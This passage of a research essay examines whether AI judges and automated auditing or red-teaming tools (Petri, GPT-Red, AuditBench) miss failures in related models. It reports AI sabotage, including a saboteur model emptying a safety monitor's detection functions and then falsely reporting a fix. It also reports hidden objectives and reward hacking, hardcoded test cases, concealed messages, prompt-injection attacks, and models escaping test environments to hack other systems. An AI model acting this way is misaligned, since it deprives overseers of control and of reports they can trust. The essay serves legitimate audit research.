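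Preferring a related model's answer in a close comparison is different from overlooking its mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring missed mistakes because it uses questions with right and wrong answers. The study covered 37 models and nine tests, from Sudoku puzzles to graduate-level science. One model solved a problem, and another read the solution, reasoned about it and judged whether it was correct.

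Their measure is how much the judge improves on the solver if the solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (solver's accuracy)

Suppose the solver is right on 60 problems out of 100, and the judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 73% of the 74 accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points over the solver's 60%. If the judge shares more of the solver's misconceptions and accepts 30 of the wrong answers, only 64% of accepted answers are right and the gain falls to 4 points. When Lu and colleagues let solvers retry up to ten times, this formula predicted the improvement well.

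Checking answers helped least when a model checked its own, slightly more when it checked those of another model in its family, and most when it checked those of a model from a different family. The gains also shrank as the solver's and judge's outputs became more similar. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

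This is the closest match so far to the concern about audits, but part of the pattern can be explained without relatedness. A strong model makes few mistakes, and they are subtle, while the answers it checks from other families include the obvious mistakes of much weaker models. A solver that is right 90% of the time can also gain at most 10 percentage points. Both effects would make checking other families' answers look more productive.

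Self-checking brought almost no gain for models trained to reason. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models have already checked their work by the time they answer. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This fits Tsui's results. When a model routinely checks its own work, a copy that checks it again mostly sees errors that the first check missed.

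### Judges and models that merely err alike

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour any model that makes similar mistakes, whoever built it. If they do, choosing a judge from another company may not avoid these effects. The researchers used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro that make sense without answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by picking an option and once in its own words. From the chosen options, the researchers measured how similar each model was to each of nine judges, using CAPA, their chance-corrected agreement score. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

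Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this must come from skill, because capable models resemble capable judges and also deserve high marks. After controlling for the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice version, the correlation dropped to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. It was weakest for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the strongest judges, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.60.

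The regressions estimate how much judges favour similar models, which correlations don't measure. At the same accuracy, a model whose CAPA similarity to the judge is 0.1 higher gets a score 4 to 11 points higher from that judge. Llama 3.1 8B was the most susceptible judge. A gap of 0.1 is large, though, because most CAPA scores in the earlier architecture comparison were below 0.1.

Goel and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). This example is weaker evidence of favoritism toward similar models than it appears, because the small Qwen model may have deserved some of its higher score. They also report in an appendix that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did particularly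 well when answering in their own words. Controlling for multiple-choice accuracy doesn't remove this advantage, so it could inflate the similarity effect for the Qwen and Gemma judges, though it is harder to see how it would do so for the Llama and Mistral judges.

The appendix also shows that the judges ranked models in a mostly sensible order but passed too many wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B was too lenient with strong and weak models alike. Qwen2.5-72B caught the wrong answers of weak models but became more lenient as the models improved. This fits the similarity explanation, since stronger models resemble Qwen2.5-72B more, but their wrong answers are probably also more plausible.

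Kim and colleagues show how shared mistakes can produce this leniency. They took the most accurate model from each company on the HELM leaderboard and used its answers as the answer key for everyone else. A model got a mark whenever it agreed with the judge. Compared with the true answers, such a key makes two kinds of error:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

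The first term is the credit the judge gives a wrong answer when it would have given the same answer itself. The second term is the credit it withholds from a correct answer because it doesn't know that answer.

Suppose a judge gets 80% of questions right and marks another model's answers correct when they match its own. The model gets 60% right. Both are right on 56% of the questions, only the judge on 24%, only the model on 4%, and neither on 16%. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, about the HELM average, the model gains 9.6 points from wrong answers the judge accepts and loses 4 from right answers it rejects. Its judged accuracy is 65.6%, which is 5.6 points too high. If the model is closely related to the judge and their wrong answers match 80% of the time, its judged accuracy is 68.8%, or 8.8 points too high. The judge accepts 24% of the model's wrong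 answers in the first case and 32% in the second.

If the two swap roles and the weaker model judges the stronger one, the judged accuracy is again 65.6%, which is now 14.4 points too low. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. An earlier model judging its stronger successor on facts would tend to mark too many correct answers wrong while still missing the errors the two models share.

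The study's setup guarantees the effect, since the judge never reads the other model's answer. A real judge reads the reasoning, so it may find a flaw, or it may find the argument convincing and accept a mistake it wouldn't have made itself. Goel and colleagues had judges read the answers and found a bias in the same direction. They don't claim that similarity causes it, because proving that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do.

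Another of their experiments suggests that differences between models are useful. They trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved most where the two had made different mistakes before training (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 with the gap in accuracy held fixed). The smaller models could help because they knew some things that the larger ones didn't. By analogy, a weaker judge with different knowledge might catch errors that a stronger judge related to the target model misses.

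None of these experiments tested whether a judge excuses misconduct that it would have engaged in itself, and misconduct has no answer key. The results on written criteria are still a mild warning. A list of forbidden behaviours should help a judge that knows a rule but wouldn't have applied it unprompted, although it won't help if the judge and the target misread the rule in the same way.

### Correct answers, panels and human labels

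A judge that is given the correct answer does not need to know it already. To check their judges, Goel and colleagues showed five strong models the question, the answer to be marked and all the options, with the correct one indicated, and took the majority verdict. Judges given the correct answer also largely agree with one another. In a check of his method, Tsui had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 compare 238 final answers with the known solutions, and all three gave the same verdict on 95.0% of them.

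An audit can sometimes give the judge something like an answer key. In the earlier example of the lying helper agent, a log of the commands it actually ran would expose the lie even to a judge that isn't naturally suspicious. But a log shows only what happened. The judge must still decide whether the target had permission to do it or misled the user about it.

Panels reduce errors that their members don't share. If three judges each pass 24% of wrong answers, independently of one another, a majority of them will pass 14.5%. If one objection is enough to send an answer to a human reader, only 1.4% of wrong answers will pass. But if each judge also rejects about 7% of right answers, as in the example above, readers will have to examine almost a fifth of the right answers too. If the three judges all make the same mistakes, 24% of wrong answers will pass under either rule.

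Awuni and colleagues found that changing which models sat on a judging panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. Balancing the families prevents one family's preferences from dominating, but doesn't correct mistakes that every family makes. Similarly, showing each pair of answers in both orders cancels a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first, but if its choice changes with the order, the pair becomes a tie and any real preference is lost.

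The remaining option is to measure the judge's errors against human labels and correct for them. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this separately for every combination of judge and model. To extend their example, suppose the related model is wrong on 40% of questions and the judge marks 31.2% of its answers wrong. Correcting with the judge's error rates on the unrelated model raises the estimate to 35.4%, which is still 4.6 points too low because the judge shares some of the related model's mistakes. Correcting with the judge's error rates on the related model would recover the full 40%.

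To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 24% and 32%, a study needs nearly 500 labelled failures for each model. Human labels are also imperfect. The two researchers in Awuni's study agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, and the study had already excluded another annotator for poor quality.

The labelled failures must include ones the judge passed. People who read only the transcripts the judge flagged can find its false alarms but not its misses. When failures are rare, finding the misses means reading many harmless transcripts. In an audit of 3,200 sessions per model, about the size of Anthropic's for Opus 5, a failure that occurs in 1% of sessions would appear about 32 times, and people would have to read every transcript to find them all.

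## Automated audits and red-teaming systems in use

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns judges. The systems developers use to search real models for failures also give some idea of how well a model can provoke failures in a related model, although they weren't built to measure this. Two companies have published enough detail to be useful. Anthropic has described Petri, its auditing tool, and OpenAI has described GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its own models.

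### A Petri audit, step by step

To start a Petri audit, a person writes a seed instruction in ordinary prose to test a suspicion, for example that a model will endorse a bad idea if the user claims expertise. In one seed that Anthropic published, the tester plays a partner in a wealth-management firm who asks an AI adviser for portfolio recommendations. According to the client files, the adviser will get new instructions tomorrow to favour high-risk investments, which earn the firm more in fees. The aim is to see whether the adviser does anything to protect its present goals.

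The software gives each seed to a separate copy of the tester. The tester writes the target's system prompt, plays the user, and invents the target's tools and their results. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach, or write the beginning of the target's reply. Early testers rarely went back. When a target refused, they kept asking in similar ways or with more pressure, and the target usually refused again. Anthropic rewrote the testers' instructions because of this.

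The judge then copies out the important passages of the transcript and uses them to write a summary and to score the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions. Anthropic found that making the judge quote first substantially reduced its tendency to invent details. However, judges occasionally marked a transcript as misaligned even when the written definition explicitly excluded it. Adding vaguer categories such as "disappointing behavior" seemed to help.

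Finally, people sort the transcripts by score, read the most interesting ones and revise the seeds. They may never read a transcript that the judge passes, so they can easily miss that the judge is too lenient.

### Five models in both roles

When Petri launched, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as tester and judge. Each tester ran every seed once on each target, and all five judges scored every transcript, producing 7,770 transcripts and 38,850 scorings. Anthropic used models from different developers to dilute the biases of any one model, and the design also lets readers look for those biases.

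The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed reasonably well with both the Anthropic and the OpenAI judges. Judges are noisy. In preliminary experiments, when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

GPT-5 is the only judge that Anthropic says may favour its own family, because of the lenient scores it gave three OpenAI targets, described earlier. It agreed more closely with the other judges on the remaining targets, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it was not equally lenient towards all of the company's models. Anthropic calls the evidence of family bias slight. The other OpenAI judge, o4-mini, rated transcripts as less misaligned regardless of which company made the target, and tended to give scores of either 1 or 10.

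The other judges are not a neutral standard either, because two of the four were Claude models and Anthropic had tuned the judge's instructions for Claude Opus 4.1. If Claude models are too strict with the three targets that GPT-5 favoured, a fair judge would look lenient by comparison.

GPT-5 seemed better than the other four testers at auditing the Claude Sonnet models. Two of those four were Claude models, so shared blind spots could explain the result. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are no more closely related to Claude than GPT-5 is, and Anthropic reports no such advantage for them, so GPT-5 may just have been a good tester. If shared blind spots contributed, its lead over the Claude testers should shrink or reverse when the target is an OpenAI model. Anthropic's breakdown of scores by target, tester and judge would allow this check, but Anthropic comments only on the Sonnet result.

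Anthropic warns that it is hard to say with confidence that any tester is better than the others. In earlier experiments with different tester instructions, o4-mini elicited much more misbehaviour than the rest. If rewording the instructions can change which tester looks best, a small effect from the tester and target being related would be hard to detect, especially with only 111 conversations for each pair.

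In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), one model reviewed the verdicts of another, the judge. A reviewer from the judge's own family corrected three kinds of bias less well than a reviewer from a different family, but the best reviewer depended on the kind of bias.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five models on the judging panel, but it still scored worst of all 14 targets for deceiving users without being asked to.

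### Where the tester's ideas come from

Anthropic compared a random sample of messages that testers wrote in the role of user with a large public collection of real chats. Although the testers were told to write in lower case and make spelling mistakes, their messages contained 5.8 times as many questions as real ones, were 3.5 times as emotionally intense and varied less in sentence structure. The testers also overused "curious", and used "genuine" 183 times, "philosophical" 112 times and "consciousness" 107 times as often as real users did.

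Some of this probably comes from the seeds, one of which is a request for a Socratic dialogue about the foundations of ethics. Anthropic also reports one set of counts for all the messages, so the counts can't show whether Claude testers write in a way that suits Claude targets. But they do show that the search is narrow. A tester that keeps sending thoughtful questions may miss failures that appear only when a hurried user gives curt orders.

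AI testers also depend on people for new hypotheses. In 2025 Anthropic said current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at turning one seed scenario into many variants. People still wrote most of the scenarios for the Opus 5 audit in July 2026.

For a study of whistleblowing, where a model reports wrongdoing on its own initiative, Anthropic researchers read transcripts of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and guessed at four factors that might trigger the behaviour. They then used Petri to test these guesses by running controlled versions of the scenarios on several companies' models. Three factors had substantial effects: how much freedom the model had to act, whether the organisation's leaders were involved, and whether anything wrong was actually happening. The fourth, melodramatic hints such as "The FDA cannot find out about this", had a measurable effect only on Sonnet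 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.

This quirk is a modest example of how relatedness between models can help a search for faults. People noticed it in one Claude model, and it turned up in another but not in unrelated models. A developer that knows the faults of its earlier models has a good list of things to look for in the next one, though the list won't include new faults.

The hypotheses people supply also limit what Petri can find. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used Petri to search for hidden preferences in models. Petri's standard seeds and scores are designed for misbehaviour, so they miss many preferences that are merely odd. The study kept the software but replaced the seeds, the scoring and the tester's instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both tester and judge, but the blind spot came from what people had told the tool to look for, so a tester from another company would have had the same problem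 with the standard seeds.

### Later versions and current practice

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Staff brainstormed behaviours, drew on real incidents and safety research, and tested drafts on a few models. They sometimes included older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to check whether a seed could elicit misbehaviour at all. This may favour seeds that catch the faults of older Claude models.

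The new version also tries to make tests harder for targets to recognise. A separate model checks each of the tester's messages and asks for a rewrite if one seems implausible. People also rewrote existing seeds, because the tester had been filling gaps in vague ones with unrealistic details. For Claude targets, the median reduction in how often models voiced suspicion of a test was 47.3% with both changes, 37.2% with the checker alone and 21.7% with the new seeds alone.

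The changes also made several targets take less drastic action on their own initiative. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and thought the likely reason was that opportunities for misbehaviour now came later and among mundane material, so some targets missed them. A lower score could therefore mean that the tester had become worse at provoking the failure.

The two best-behaved targets, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came from the developers that also supplied both testers and two of the three judges. Either better training or leniency from related testers and judges could explain their results, and scores averaged over all testers and judges can't show which.

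Petri 3.0, which changed the software's architecture, came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an outside organisation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

Other researchers also use closely related models as testers. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5.5 was both tester and judge for versions of GPT-4.1 trained on differently filtered chat data. The mix of developers in Petri's public comparisons is not typical:

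| Audit | Testers | Judges | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri launch, October 2025 | GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 | the same five | 111 |
| Petri 2.0, January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 5 before release, July 2026 | a version of Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos | Mythos 5 | about 1,600 |
| *Alignment Forecasting*, September 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 1,500 |

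To reduce bias, Anthropic used testing models from more than one developer when it compared many companies' models. But when it audited its own new model, where a missed failure would matter more, the testers and the judge all came from the same model family as the target.

*Alignment Forecasting* also shows that a result can depend on how long the tester's conversations run. The study compared a model trained on data filtered using forecasts of misalignment with one trained on unfiltered data. In conversations of up to 30 turns, the filtered model scored 0.09 points worse than the original GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale of concern, and the unfiltered model scored 0.13 points worse. At 10 turns the order reversed, with the filtered model 0.31 points worse and the unfiltered model 0.26. The differences are tiny, and the study used only one tester and one judge, so it is unclear whether a different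 pair would have produced either ranking.

### GPT-Red, a tester made from its target

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the strongest evidence that a tester can find failures in a related system. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built the system to find prompt injections. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them although its user didn't ask it to.

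GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and was trained to attack OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5, so it began training as a copy of one of its targets.

In each round of training, GPT-Red receives a task that a target model is carrying out, a place where it may insert text, and a goal such as leaking private data. It can test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. A filter rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the target earns one for resisting it and completing its original task. Both learn from the result, so GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks as the targets improve. The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

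The finished GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on scenarios outside its training, taken from a 2025 public competition in which people wrote prompt injections. They replaced the human attacks with ones written by AI models and used GPT-5.1 as the target. Without access to the target, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people had. It did much better when it could try drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still, succeeding in far more scenarios than the human testers.

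The earlier calculation about repeated searches assumed that a second run has the same chance of success in each situation as the first, which may not hold when a tester can try drafts on the target. In a separate experiment, a tester that saw the result of each attempt before making the next succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. So feedback can reduce what a tester misses, but only within the scenario someone has given it.

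GPT-Red's success refutes the strong claim that a model can't find weaknesses in its close relatives, but it doesn't show that being related to its targets helped. Wallace and colleagues also ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. The two models did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. They have nearly the same lineage, so the difference comes from GPT-Red's training. A tester that started from another company's model and had equal training might have found more failures or fewer, but nobody has published that comparison.

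It refutes the claim only for provoking a failure, which is one of the three steps at which a search can fail. People or software supplied the scenarios and goals, so GPT-Red did not have to think of them. Success was often easy to recognise, since a program can check whether an agent revealed a secret code. Testing for prompt injection also requires little judgment about what conduct is acceptable, and that judgment is where a related judge seems most likely to share the target's errors.

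### One target or several

GPT-Red's training shows that a tester's blind spots can come from its targets as well as from its lineage. In early experiments with a single target, the tester often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the tester trained against a fixed target, it became better at attacking that target and worse at attacking others.

Training the tester against many targets, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, widened its search. In one demonstration, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the tester had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses.

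GPT-Red's targets were OpenAI's own models, so it should be good at finding weaknesses that OpenAI's models have had before. It would have a harder time finding a weakness that first appears in the next model, or a kind of attack that none of its training scenarios allowed for. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that beating people on one set of scenarios doesn't make GPT-Red universally better, because people may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red".

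### Two results on GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. It held back the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks for testing and trained the model on the rest. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, although a grading error made one appear to succeed.

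Both results are good, but the one on human attacks is better evidence that GPT-5.6 is robust in general. GPT-5.6 had been trained against GPT-Red's attacks, so a low success rate for GPT-Red could mean only that the model had learned to resist that particular tester.

Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, the tester can find 70 of them, and training on the tester's attacks removes 66 of those 70. The tester now finds only 4, so its success has dropped by 94%, but 34 weaknesses remain, including 30 it can't find. If people chose their attacks without regard to what the tester can find, about a third of the attacks that used to work would still work. But none of the human attacks on GPT-5.6 worked, which suggests that the training also removed weaknesses GPT-Red had not found.

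However, the human attacks were a fixed set from 2025, and their writers could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues note that models can overfit to known attack patterns and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. GPT-Red did adapt, which is the main reason to give its low success rate any weight. New attacks on GPT-5.6 by people or an unrelated tester would be more convincing evidence.

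Tester and target also become more closely related with each round of training. Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. Wallace and colleagues describe this as a flywheel, in which each more robust model helps train a stronger tester. If the two improve only against each other, weaknesses that neither has encountered can survive every round.

### Family, ability and refusal

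Other studies of attacks suggest that a tester's ability matters more than its family. A target from the tester's family can be easier to break. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026), a Qwen tester succeeded 41.8% of the time against a Qwen target and 29.3% against one of Google's Gemma models. But a Gemma tester succeeded only 23.8% of the time against the same Gemma target, and Zhu and Yang conclude that matching families is not the main reason a tester succeeds. Separating the effect of family from differences in the testers' ability and the targets' resistance would also require a Gemma tester against the Qwen target.

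In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of models and found that the tester's success rate falls sharply once the target is more capable than the tester. This gives a developer with a leading model a reason to test it with related models, since the only testers of comparable ability may be its own models and those of a few rivals. A weaker, unrelated model might share fewer blind spots with the target but still find fewer failures.

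*ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) points out that testers like Petri's may also refuse to act out catastrophic scenarios, causing audits to underestimate the risk. Related models that learned to refuse the same requests would probably leave the same gaps. Anthropic avoided much of this problem in the Opus 5 audit by using a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual refusal training. A company can easily make such a version of its own model but normally can't get one of a rival's model, so an unrelated tester may refuse where a related one would not.

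### Failures that surfaced after testing

The clearest examples of failures that surfaced after automated testing are the two Opus 5 faults described earlier, its overconfident claims and its use of unchecked reports from helper agents. Both suggest gaps in what the audit covered or scored, rather than a blind spot caused by the auditor and the tested model being related.

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Claude models got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, and that OpenAI reported similar behaviour by its models. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic blamed "a failure of operational security" and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. ITPro does not list shared lineage between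 testers and targets as a cause.

ITPro also reports that one outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. That does not establish that the firm was at fault. But any weakness the three companies' tests shared could have come from the test environment rather than the models. The test environment is part of what Ghanem and Al-Bander call substrate.

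Simulated audits may predict such incidents poorly, whichever model does the testing. In Petri, the tester makes up the results of the target's actions, so the target never has a real way out. Related models can detect motivated reasoning, however, as the case of the 120 deleted jobs showed.

A developer may revise its first explanation of an incident. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic attributed the hacking to misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" in a letter to Congress and later walked this back. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, both companies had published further reports of misalignment by October.

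If the explanation of an incident doesn't mention shared lineage, that is weak evidence that lineage played no part, because an ordinary investigation wouldn't reveal its role. To find out, an investigator would have to recreate the situation in an audit, replacing the tester and judge with equally capable models from another lineage. This is easier than usual after an incident, because investigators already know which failure to look for.

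## Tests with failures planted on purpose

Researchers who plant failures in a target can measure what share of them a tester misses. If they plant twenty and the tester finds thirteen, it has missed 35%. In an ordinary search, that share can't be calculated because nobody knows how many failures the target has. An investigator who works backwards from an incident learns of only one failure that the audit missed.

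In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model, and another group that doesn't know what the flaw is tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The model was trained to pursue high scores from its training process instead of what users wanted, which is a form of reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams worked it out, according to *AuditBench*. The testers were people, so the game provides no evidence about related models. It is also hard to repeat, because a team that has heard the answer can't play again and there are few experts to recruit.

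### Agents as players

In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents. One agent, the investigator, played the game that Marks and colleagues had designed. It could chat with the target, search the target's training data by meaning and use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activations. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

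The many combined runs succeeded 42% of the time, about the same as the 43% chance of at least one success in four independent attempts with a 13% chance each. Some successes may have been lost because the combining agent had to pick the right finding out of many wrong ones. Investigators settling on the same early guess would also lower the combined rate. The 42% may also be too high, because Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it.

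Another agent was told which behaviour to look for and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A red-teaming agent had the task closest to a real audit. It found seven of ten planted behaviours without a hint, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. With only ten behaviours, the agent's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

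The misses were concentrated in a few behaviours. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the test-building and red-teaming agents both had trouble with subtle quirks such as self-promotion and research sandbagging (deliberately doing research badly). They also struggled with hardcoding test cases, a hard-to-elicit quirk in which the model writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

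The agents and their targets were all Claude models, so a related tester can evidently find most planted behaviours. Anthropic reported no runs with another company's model as tester, so it is unclear whether an outside tester would have found more. The result is also weaker evidence about shared blind spots than it seems, because the researchers planted each flaw only in the target. A shared sense of what counts as normal conduct could still have made the tester overlook a flaw, but the test did not include flaws that both models had inherited, which worry auditors most.

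### Catching saboteurs

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew a good deal about Anthropic's internal work, trained three copies of it to sabotage the company, and mixed these with two harmless models. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor. It made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed.

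Anthropic's internal version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs among the models. He got all five right, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

On its own, the automated auditor singled out only one of the three sabotaging models. It had also provoked sabotage by the other two, and its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged that sabotage, but the overall report left it out. The average scores of those two models were no worse than those of the harmless models, which themselves misbehaved more than a released Claude model does. Rare events barely change an average, so if ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is only about 2.04.

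A failure can also be lost after a tester has thought of it, triggered it and recognised it. An unrelated tester would not have helped here, but reading the highest-scoring transcripts did.

The tester and targets were again related, and the tester still provoked sabotage from models that rarely committed it openly. But the task was fairly easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade the audit and the sabotage had spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. Even so, Bowman missed some evidence. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors".

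### Fourteen behaviours, fifty-six targets

Each of these studies had only a few targets. *AuditBench*, published in early 2026, has 56, all built from one base model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They cover fourteen behaviours, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, with four targets for each. Two of the four learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from invented documents that describe it. All of them were then trained to conceal it. Half were trained on examples of concealment, and for the other half the training also penalised confessions.

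The tester, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the target's system prompt and talk with it, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After 25,000 tokens of work, it had to submit ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The search counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the guesses matched. The researchers ran 16 searches for each target and tool.

Allowing ten guesses is lenient, since a tester that always listed flattery would succeed on every flattery target without speaking to it. Even so, the tester succeeded in only 35.5% of searches when all it could do was chat.

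| Tool added to chat | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Reports from Petri's standard seeds | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the target's reply. In user sampling, the target writes the user's message, and in text completion, it continues raw text outside any conversation. The helper, another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results.

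Plain chat was enough for behaviours that appear in almost every reply, such as flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion. The tester found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 searches. It often missed behaviours that depend on a particular situation, and in its March 2026 summary *AuditBench* names three examples:

- Contextual optimism: the target gives only positive feedback, but only to Anthropic researchers.
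- Data poisoning: the target hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it believes it is generating training data.
- Secret loyalty: the target favours Russia in discussions of policy.

To find planted behaviours that appear only in certain situations, the tester has to guess the situation first. User sampling with a helper model solved this for contextual optimism, because the target itself wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The tester then compared how the target treated different users, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 searches, depending on how the target had learned it. The tester relied less on its own imagination because the target supplied the idea. A similar method could help with shared blind spots when testers think up scenarios, at least when the target's training has left such traces.

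Self-promotion was easy to find here, but Anthropic's earlier agents struggled to find it. How hard a planted behaviour is to find therefore depends on the model and how the researchers planted it, as well as on the behaviour itself. Averaged over the tools, searches succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of target, which had learned from documents and had only seen examples of concealment. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest kind, which had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing. On the hardest targets, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

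### When evidence doesn't help the agent

*AuditBench* also checked each tool without the investigator agent. The researchers ran the tool on a fixed set of prompts and asked a model whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents often underuse a good tool. In two thirds of the searches that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. The helper's version reliably brought out certain behaviours in the document-trained targets, but agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of searches for those behaviours.

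Tools can also distract the agents that use them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, agents identified a target's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 searches, compared with 17 without them, but they identified the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60 without them. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which these targets were not hiding. Steering a target towards honesty made it confess to faults it did not have.

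Finally, an agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target became wildly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, a much more familiar fault. In other searches, an interpretability tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint that the target was hardcoding test cases, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the hardcoding.

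This makes it harder to attribute a miss to shared lineage. A related tester may have had the evidence and mishandled it for reasons that have nothing to do with the target. Every search in the study used the same model as tester, so it is unknown whether testers from other companies would have misread the enthusiasm in the same way.

This tester and its targets had unrelated base models, but their lineages overlapped because Claude models wrote the conversations and documents that taught the targets their behaviours. A Claude model also devised the scenarios for those conversations. The tester and its helper then had to think of scenarios in which the behaviours would show, and a tester from another company might have found those scenarios harder to guess.

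### The comparison nobody has run

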